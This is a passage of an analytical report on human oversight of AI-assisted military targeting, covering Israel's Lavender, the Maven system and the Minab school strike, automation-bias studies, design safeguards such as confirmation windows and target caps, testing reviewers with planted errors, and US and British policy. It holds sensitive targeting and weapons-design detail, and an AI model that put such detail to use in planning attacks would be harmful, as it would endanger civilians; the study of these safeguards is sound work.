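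That check would catch very few of those errors. The officers said Lavender had mistakenly marked men who shared a name with a fighter or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and a reviewer who only confirms that the target is male will approve them all. If the 10 percent error rate held for everyone Lavender marked, it marked about 3,700 people by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

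The two accounts could both be accurate, because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure. Testimony from six people with firsthand experience is substantial evidence that hurried approvals happened. It can't establish how common they were, and no outsider has examined the system's logs. The 20-second figure appears to come from one of the six. The Guardian's report doesn't corroborate Abraham's, because it used the same testimony, which he had shared with the newspaper.

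A staff shortage is a weak excuse for 20-second reviews. Checking 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours. With 26 reviewers working each day, the army could have finished in six weeks while staying within the 70 percent limit, and an army the size of Israel's could probably have found that many reviewers. The officers' account suggests that the army chose not to try longer reviews, though even ten minutes may not have been enough to expose a mistaken identity.

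### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and U.S. forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Much of the planning used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. The article adds that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ranked targets by importance within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

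The military has confirmed using AI only in general terms. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports that on March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command (Centcom), said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. The details about Claude come from the press. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) cites multiple sources familiar with U.S. operations who said that such tools flagged potential targets for commanders.

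At 1,000 strikes in a day, the average interval between strikes is about 86 seconds. An opinion article in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, presents this as the time available for each targeting decision, but that would be true only if one person made all the decisions, one after another, on the day itself. Many people worked on the list in parallel, and they had begun before the war. The pace also fell after the first day. Europa Press' *EEUU confirma el uso de herramientas de Inteligencia Artificial* reports more than 5,500 targets by March 11, which implies roughly 400 a day after the first.

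Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into one of the first day's strikes gave better evidence of haste. They told Bloomberg that staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. They also said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalize targets. The article, which also appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), doesn't give the time anyone spent on a particular target.

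### The Minab school

That first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people (as many as 175 by some counts), including at least 123 children. Different people tend to blame the strike on old data, human carelessness or AI, and the evidence for these explanations varies in quality.

The evidence is strongest that the data was out of date. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the U.S. military's main intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite pictures show that by about 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had a website and was active on social media.

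In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database. Like the screeners in the Uruzgan case, the analyst had information that should have stopped the attack, but it never reached the people who chose the target.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and didn't show the school. But imagery of that age would date from about 2019, after the soccer pitch appeared, so the pictures may have been older than reported, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognized. A longer look would have helped only in the second case.

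Human decisions explain why nobody caught the old label. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, no member of Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced that team from ten people to one, and commanders had also chosen not to involve it in planning. These reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. It is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake, but they normally include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and the school was easy to find.

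AI's role is the hardest to establish. The site entered Maven with its old label and was among the recommended targets for the first day, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the software raised its priority or just passed it along. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans, because people had maintained the outdated data. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Military Times article puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, but that figure is a poor guide to this strike because the school came from a database, not from software misreading an image.

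The officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence and relied on it too much. It is unclear why they expected this. If they assumed the data was sound because Maven gave no warning, they made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students in the flight simulator. Maven could then have contributed to the deaths without malfunctioning, and Palantir's statement would still be true.

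Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon has not published its report, which officials describe as nearly complete. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers were planning in mid-October to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest. That article and the one in The Free Press Journal both draw on Bloomberg, so they add little independent support.

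Operators can retarget newer Tomahawks in flight, but nobody who could have diverted these two appears to have known of any error.

### What happens to the time that software saves

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the U.S. House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on AI in targeting. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps make, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Minab supports their point about approval, since people approved that target and this did not protect anyone. It is less clear evidence that speed is a problem, because the database entry had been wrong for years before there was any time pressure.

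Hegseth answers such criticism by saying that humans, not AI, make the decisions. That may well be accurate, but his answer doesn't address whether the humans had the time and information to decide well.

Defenders' better argument for these systems is that faster sorting leaves people more time to think. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a video that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems before Maven replaced those systems. Copying coordinates between screens doesn't improve anyone's judgment, and each copy is a chance for a mistake. Software can also check the data. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to an unnamed person familiar with the work.

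The article in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes AI that constantly challenges recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It also concedes that software can shape a commander's decision by determining which options the commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

Software that sorts information faster gives analysts more time to review each target only if commanders don't use all the time saved to process more targets. Suppose five analysts each need 10 minutes to sort the information on a target and 2 minutes to review it, and so together process 25 targets an hour. New software cuts the sorting to 1 minute. If the commander still wants 25 targets an hour, the analysts can spend 11 minutes reviewing each one. If the commander wants as many as possible, the analysts keep the 2-minute review and process 100 an hour.

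In the second case, each review is as careful as before. But if 5 percent of the targets are wrong and a 2-minute review catches 60 percent of those, the team goes from approving one wrong target every two hours to approving four. The commander may have good reasons for wanting 100 targets, such as destroying launchers before they fire, but these are reasons for speed, and a commander who gives them can't also claim that the software gave reviewers more time.

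The officials' account suggests that in Iran, much of the time Maven saved was used to move faster. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, planners had less time to finalize targets, and most of the staff who might have looked for civilians were gone. Nobody outside the military knows how long reviewers spent on each target before and during the war, so the claim that Maven gave them more time to think remains untested.

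## Designs and procedures that help operators catch errors

Most measures that help operators catch errors require commanders to act more slowly, assign more staff or attack fewer targets. Some give operators more time or help them recognize a wrong recommendation, while others reduce the number of recommendations they have to judge. Commanders can also limit in advance what the weapon may attack, since operators will still miss some errors.

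### More time before impact

The simplest way to gain time is to check earlier. An operator who looks for bystanders while a munition is still circling has minutes instead of seconds, and can send it around again to see the far side of a truck. People may arrive later, so the operator still has to look again during the dive, but only for what has changed. The extra circling drains the battery and gives the target time to leave or the defenders time to shoot.

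A slower approach also gives the operator more time. The munition in the earlier example dives at 40 meters per second, and the operator needs about 11 seconds to turn it away. If a pedestrian steps into view when the munition is 320 meters out, the operator has 8 seconds and succeeds about 21 percent of the time. At 20 meters per second, the same distance gives 16 seconds, and the chance rises to about 83 percent. But defenders also get twice as long to shoot at the munition, and many winged models would stall at half speed.

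A third option is to make the munition break off unless the operator confirms the attack again during the dive. Suppose it accepts this confirmation only between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. If a pedestrian appears with 8 seconds left, the video takes half a second to arrive and the operator takes 2 seconds to notice something wrong, which leaves 5.5 seconds. The operator then only has to withhold the confirmation, without working out who the person is or reaching for an abort button. The munition turns away 2 seconds before impact, which is just enough time to miss.

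This design spares the pedestrian even though the operator was too slow to order an abort. It can't protect anyone who appears in the last four seconds or so, and it does little good if the operator confirms out of habit. Its main drawback is lost attacks, because a jammer that blocks the confirmation also stops the attack. Any default for a lost link involves the same trade-off.

### Approval compared with veto

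Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared approval and veto in 2002. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were searching for targets. In one version the operator did the work by hand, in another the software proposed actions and waited for approval, and in the third it acted unless the operator vetoed. The software's advice was always right for half of the participants, while the experimenters made 5 percent of it wrong for the other half without warning them.

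People performed clearly better with approval than with manual control or veto. The result supports the idea that people work better when software does the preparation but can't proceed without their approval. However, each group had only six people, and the experiment measured how well they completed a mission rather than how many civilians they spared. The MIT experiment with four drones had a consistent result, since more friendly targets were destroyed in the version with a veto, but it was also very small.

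Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, also prefer requiring operator approval because it keeps the operator engaged, except when there is almost no time to respond. They present a design philosophy and no new experiment, but the exception makes sense for defense against incoming missiles.

Requiring approval helps only if operators know which of their actions counts as approval. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the Army put Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. ARI, citing a later study by Hawley, reports that this safeguard failed when the Navy F/A-18 appeared. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, but this let the system attack automatically. He either didn't know that it would or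 forgot under pressure. Central Command's public summary instead says that the command center ordered the launch.

### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The minimum would apply to attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles or ships. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, some of which have only milliseconds to act. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The military could set longer minimums where there are many civilians.

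The figure comes mainly from the driver research described earlier, which suggests that people need about three to seven seconds to understand a scene. There is also some evidence that people rely more on software when rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. After seeing an AI system's estimate, they moved about halfway from their own figure toward it, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be sensible if the system is good, but moving further under time pressure is a bad sign, since a deadline doesn't make the system more accurate.

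The main objection to a five-second minimum is that an enemy without one would act faster. ARI accepts that the minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. It replies that American forces already put up with delays in their data and that people supervising fast systems such as Aegis still get a few seconds to intervene.

The objection is weak for most attacks on the ground. A truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers about 83 meters in five seconds, and tracking software can keep it in view. The objection is much stronger when two forces are exchanging fire at close range, because soldiers on the side that waits may be killed. Commanders could waive the minimum there, but if they did so whenever the enemy was fast, it would no longer apply in the fights where operators are most rushed.

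A bigger weakness is that five seconds would have changed very little in the cases already described. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target would have complied. ARI says that the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds from detecting the Tornado to hitting it, but the Royal Air Force's inquiry said they had about a minute to decide. The exemption for incoming munitions also depends on how the software labels the target. Patriot had labeled the Tornado a missile, so the rule would have exempted that attack because of the mistake that the crew needed time to catch.

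The wording of a minimum review time also matters. If three recommendations arrive together and the clock runs on all of them at once, the operator gets less than two seconds for each. The clock would have to start when the operator opens a recommendation, and even then nobody can make the operator look at it. ARI says that time is necessary but not sufficient, and that operators also need training, a screen that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. The minimum would prevent the fastest rubber-stamping with few drawbacks, but an army could follow it and still approve nearly every wrong target.

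### Evidence before the recommendation

Operators who have enough time also need to use it well. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the usual remedies for over-reliance on a system into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

Withholding the software's answer at first can encourage operators to weigh the evidence. For example, an operator sees an unmarked picture of a truck, records what it appears to be, and only then sees the label "rocket launcher". This should weaken anchoring, because the operator already has their own answer to compare with the label.

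*Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested whether people's number estimates depend on seeing a suggested number before or after they read background information. Participants who saw the suggestion first ended up about 51 percent of the way from it to the true value, compared with 68 percent for those who saw it later. The later suggestion still influenced estimates, but less. This result comes from a single preprint, and the reported effect size is smaller than the paper's own averages imply, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size.

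Another experiment suggests that recommendations can do harm that an accuracy score doesn't reveal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people used either a design that recommended an answer or one that helped them examine hypotheses. The two groups performed equally well, but those who received recommendations settled for weaker evidence, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were affected as much as novices. In targeting, two designs could get the same overall accuracy score even if one led to more wrongful strikes and fewer missed launchers.

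Reviewing the evidence before seeing the software's label takes longer, and the extra effort is wasted on the many targets that the software labeled correctly. It is also impractical when the software is used to find one truck in an hour of video, since showing the operator that truck reveals that the software flagged it as suspicious. Designers can still hide the label and mix in some trucks that the software classified as harmless, but this gives operators more pictures to review.

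### Explanations and confidence scores

Many developers prefer to show the label with an explanation, such as a box around the supposed launch tubes. Users like explanations, but several studies suggest they can raise trust without helping people find errors.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who mark brief arousals in sleep recordings how much they trusted different methods. On average, they gave 7.3 to software that gave no reasons, 8.8 to software that explained its output, and 8.4 to their own manual work. One participant who relied on the explanations did poorly, which the study treats as a strong sign of misplaced trust. Higher trust is a problem unless people trust right answers more than wrong ones, and earlier research summarized in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that explanations increased trust in both.

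People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining what it says. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from the AI model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the more people agreed with and trusted a model, the fewer flaws they noticed in the reasoning it gave. This is only a correlation, and missing the flaws may have kept people's trust high rather than the reverse.

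Explanations can help operators catch errors when they make the system's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Telling a drone operator that a vehicle "matches the profile of a launcher" doesn't save effort, because the operator would have to identify the vehicle again to check the claim. An enlarged picture of the supposed launch tubes would make checking easier. So would the date of the newest satellite image, which might have helped the people who approved the strike on the school in Minab.

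Displaying uncertainty is meant to show operators which recommendations need more attention. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser and found that showing its confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow some wrong advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" make users less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the wording.

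A confidence score is useful only if it is accurate. ARI describes a hypothetical naval officer who has time to read a score of 94 percent but not to ask what else the target might be. If the score is accurate, about 6 in every 100 targets with that score are misidentified, which is a lot of wrongful strikes for a score that looks close to certain. The score may also be inaccurate, because software can give wrong labels high scores when a scene is unlike those it was trained on. Showing the second most likely label as well, for example "launcher 94 percent, pipe truck 5 percent", would at least let the operator know what to look for.

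### Written reasons and second reviewers

Another remedy is to make the operator give a reason before approving. Designers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation used them, for example in checklists, before AI designers did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why the AI might be wrong. Users found the most effective versions the most frustrating and cumbersome.

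Software can show operators why its predictions might be wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), such explanations have reduced over-reliance compared with explanations that support the prediction. The paper proposes showing them only when the user's trust is high, in the hope of reducing over-reliance without an equal rise in the rejection of correct advice.

These methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These risk assessments resemble targeting decisions more closely than most laboratory tasks do, because the evidence about a person is ambiguous and a mistake can cause serious harm.

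The wording of the questions operators must answer before a strike probably matters. An operator who has to type a justification for every strike will soon paste in the same sentence each time. A question with a checkable answer, such as "When did anyone last confirm who uses this building?", is harder to answer by habit, and it gives the operator a reason to stop if nobody knows.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but the gain depends on how independent their mistakes are. The careful reviewer described earlier catches 30 of 50 wrong targets among 1,000. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, the pair catches 42. But if 15 of the wrong targets look sound on the video because the intelligence behind them is out of date, neither reviewer can catch those, and the pair catches only about 34.

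A second person watching the same video adds little protection against outdated intelligence. An army would do better to give that person different evidence, such as recent intelligence about the targeted building, and to hide the first reviewer's answer. Skitka's experiment with pairs can't show how much these changes would help, because the second student in each pair had another task.

Having two people review each target can nearly double both the share of sound targets rejected and the number of reviewers needed. If either person can reject a target, two reviewers who each reject 10 percent of sound targets will together reject up to 19 percent. At 120 targets an hour and 90 seconds per review, the unit would need nine reviewers on duty instead of five. A commander could reduce the number of reviewers needed by requiring the second review only for targets near homes or schools, provided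 that the map of homes and schools is up to date.

### Caps on targets and drones

None of these methods works if the queue keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which discusses human review of AI output in general, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Capping the number of targets the software may send to reviewers prevents this.

Five reviewers who spend 90 seconds on each target and work at 70 percent of full capacity can handle 140 targets an hour, or 28 each. If every target needs two reviews, the five can handle only 70. The cap has to fall when reviewers are absent or reviews take longer, so a fixed number in a manual would soon be wrong.

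Calculated limits on how many drones one person can supervise tend to be too high. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) estimated this number in a simulation. The estimates fell by up to 67 percent, enough to reduce a prediction of 12 drones to four, once the researchers counted the time that drones spent waiting for the operator's attention. Even for highly automated drones, which the operator supervised only by vetoing decisions, the estimate fell by 36 percent.

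A cap also forces someone to decide which targets go to the reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* warns that choosing them by judging content creates a dilemma. If software picks the targets it is most confident about, it will pass along its confident mistakes and leave out the doubtful cases, where a person could help most. If it picks the doubtful cases, the reviewers will do more useful work, but only if the targets it is confident about also wait for review.

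Reviewers left to set their own priorities may not use their time well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The study recorded what participants felt and wanted but did not measure how many errors they caught. Spot checks are also much harder to defend in targeting than in grading, because skipping a target may lead to a death rather than the loss of a few points.

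A cap delays strikes on some valid targets and lets others escape. A commander can easily see these losses but usually can't see the errors the cap prevents, so a commander who can lift the cap at will may do so on the first busy night.

### Limits set before launch

Some errors will get past any reviewer, and a drone that loses its link may have no reviewer at all. Before launch, when they have hours to decide, commanders can reduce the harm from these errors by limiting where the weapon may attack, for how long, and what kind of object it may hit.

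A smaller search area gives the software fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose it mistakes 1 civilian truck in 200 for a rocket launcher, and there are 20 civilian trucks in each square kilometer. A drone that searches 5 square kilometers will see 100 trucks, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 39 percent. If it searches 1 square kilometer, the chance is under 10 percent. A time limit also reduces the risk, because new trucks drive into the area every hour and the intelligence behind the mission gets older.

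Limits on target type help most when civilians don't own anything similar. A weapon that attacks only air-defense radars is less likely to hit a family's vehicle than one that attacks trucks, though it will still kill a civilian standing beside the radar. Defining the target too loosely adds to the danger. Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles contributed to the shootdown of the Tornado.

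There is little direct evidence that such limits work. War on the Rocks notes that automated air defenses already operate without human intervention, but only within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. These systems have a long record of practical use, but it includes some disasters and concerns airspace, which is much emptier than a street.

Limits should also reflect where the software has been shown to work. According to ARI, Maven's object-recognition software was initially trained only on data from the Middle East. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was not useful for monitoring refugees there until developers added satellite images of Ukraine. ARI therefore proposes that every military AI system come with a document listing the conditions it was tested in, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for. A commander could then avoid using a drone in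 a city if its software was trained only on images of open steppe.

These limits reduce flexibility, since a drone may have to ignore a launcher parked just outside its area. They also depend on accurate navigation. If jamming gives a drone a false position, it may attack outside the area while its software reports that it is inside. The limits protect civilians only if the people who set them intend them to. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia apparently had both a set place and a list of targets, but the place was a petrol station.

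### Planting errors to test operators

An army can't assume that adding a person makes a targeting system more accurate. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. That average covers many kinds of task, however, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes studies in which people and software agents working together outperformed the agents alone. *READY or Not* concludes that developers should measure how often the reviewer succeeds, or at least state openly what they are assuming.

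*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) likewise recommends that organizations test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to make their own judgments. The most direct way to test drone crews is to plant known errors in realistic exercises. Some targets should be mislabeled, some should have a family nearby, and some should be based on outdated intelligence. In exercises with a diving munition, people should also walk into view at different distances.

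Operators being tested should not know which targets are wrong or how many errors there are. For each error, testers should record whether the operator stopped the attack and, if so, how long after the error became visible. A stop counts only if it comes before the last point at which the attack can be aborted. The results should include the slowest times as well as the average.

Testers must also count the valid targets that operators reject, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. If testers report only one of these, almost any design or procedure can look good.

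Operators' confidence is a poor substitute for these counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI system that wrote code. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

An operator who catches every planted error in a test may still miss some real ones. If the true miss rate is *m* and the errors are independent, the chance of catching all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 59 errors and a miss rate of 5 percent, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Catching all 59 therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, a miss rate below about 5 percent. If the operator misses any, the test needs more planted errors to support the same conclusion.

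| Errors missed in the test | Planted errors needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Planted errors needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The result applies only to the conditions and mix of errors tested. A crew that caught 59 errors on clear video by day may do much worse at night, under jamming or at the end of a long shift. If the 59 errors include about 20 of each of three kinds, a perfect score supports only the claim that the miss rate for any one kind is below about 14 percent. And if one excellent officer caught all of them, the result is little evidence of how well that officer's colleagues would do.

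A test that compares two designs must include even more errors. If operators caught 48 of 59 errors with one screen and 42 of 59 with another, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

The hardest part of the test is keeping errors rare. If 1 target in 20 is wrong, a test with 59 errors needs 1,180 targets, or almost 30 hours of review at 90 seconds each. If 1 in 100 is wrong, it takes nearly 150 hours. Testers could finish in 6 hours by making every fourth target wrong, but people who encounter errors that often stay alert for them, so the score would be too high. Spreading a realistic test over many crews and weeks is slow but gives a more accurate score.

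Existing experiments rarely come close to this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of AI oversight for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), with U.S. military cadets and members of the public, has some of the needed features. Participants first identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. But each person judged only ten aircraft, too few to produce the complacency that builds up over months of correct advice.

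Instead of relying on short tests, armies could adapt a method from airport security. Screening machines sometimes insert a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then identify it as fictional as soon as the screener responds. An army could similarly plant false targets among those its analysts review during ordinary work, as long as no weapon could be assigned to one. Because analysts would never know whether the next target was false, these tests would measure their vigilance and probably improve it. Cowen and Williams recommend regular practice with simulated critical events to improve vigilance. Planting false targets is far too dangerous once a munition is in the air, so armies would still have to test the final seconds on a range.

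## What law and policy require, and who is responsible

Under the law of war, armed forces must stop an attack once they learn that it is unlawful. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which binds every state.

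The duty does not protect every bystander. If a pedestrian walks up to a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, the operator may lawfully let the attack continue, because one death might not be excessive compared with the benefit of destroying the launcher. If the target is an empty supply truck, the same pedestrian could make the attack unlawful. The operator therefore has to judge, in the last seconds, both how much the target matters and who is standing beside it.

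### What the duty demands of someone who can't stop the attack

If an operator's video has cut out, no error has become apparent to them, and if the command link has failed, they can't cancel the attack. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, the operator in the earlier example who finishes a correction 3 seconds too late has broken no rule. Analysts like the Florida screeners in the Uruzgan case, who saw a child but had no authority over the strike, would not have broken one either.

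Other parts of Article 57 require the people who plan the attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. Their choices include whether the drone has a link and what it does if the link fails. If a drone on a fiber-optic cable could have done the same job on a city street, a commander who instead sent a drone that nobody could recall may struggle to show that they took every feasible precaution.

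However, Article 57 doesn't require an attacker to be able to cancel until the moment of impact. Such a rule would prohibit artillery. A shell lands within a known margin of where its crew aimed it, but a drone that picks its own target does so when it is too late for anyone to object. Its planners therefore need to know much more about what it might find. At Zaporizhzhia, the attack couldn't be aborted after launch, so its lawfulness depended on what the Russian planners knew and intended when they chose a petrol station.

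### American policy

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. A U.S. government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that human judgment means decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can make all of those decisions before launch, so a drone that nobody can stop afterward may still comply.

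For some weapons, the directive also requires a review in which three senior officials must approve the system before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers. Whether a weapon needs the review depends mostly on whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

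| Arrangement | How the 2023 directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided missile that a crew steers | Outside the directive | No |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance, after a pilot picks the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised interceptor that defends a base against incoming weapons | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| Drone that finds its own ground target | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived |
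| Software such as Maven that proposes targets | Not a weapon system | No |

The exemption for supervised interceptors is sensible, but the gap at the bottom of the table is harder to defend. The directive's review would not have examined Maven before the Iran war, because a person approves each target and Maven does not fire the weapon itself.

Some of the directive's other requirements would help an operator catch errors. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and testers must try the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, break off, or ask the operator for further input. But the directive sets no minimum time for review and no minimum share of errors that operators must catch, so an army could comply even if its operators failed to catch most targeting errors.

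On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon had not released the new version by late that month. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

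The memorandum gives only a few hints about the revision. It calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That describes the operator's job fairly well, but the memorandum doesn't specify how quickly anyone must be able to act. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The paragraph on accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, and it doesn't mention people killed by mistake in a strike.

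Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of such weapons. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### The Anthropic dispute

Suppliers can also try to limit what an army does with their software. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to remove restrictions on using its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other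 by two votes to one.

Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. That would be a serious hazard, but soldiers can plan around a restriction they know about beforehand more easily than around a sudden shutdown. The dispute also largely did not affect decision support, since press accounts describe Claude ranking targets for human approval in Iran.

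The June memorandum firmly supports the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company may be able to block or disable an AI system that troops depend on. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how an army fights. But if suppliers can't insist on limits, the limits have to come from the directive, which the same administration is rewriting.

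### Britain

British policy is similarly flexible. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry says the right amount of involvement depends on the weapon and the setting, and it doesn't define involvement as a person approving each strike. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, and it has long maintained that existing law is sufficient.

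Britain took the same position in Geneva in November 2026, when it was among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the London charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticizes the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure may matter more than the choice of words, because an army that doesn't record whom its strikes kill can't tell whether the human involvement it promises is catching any errors.

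### What the September text lost

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 an expert group in Geneva agreed on elements of possible rules. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the final day revising the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary of Washington Post reporting.

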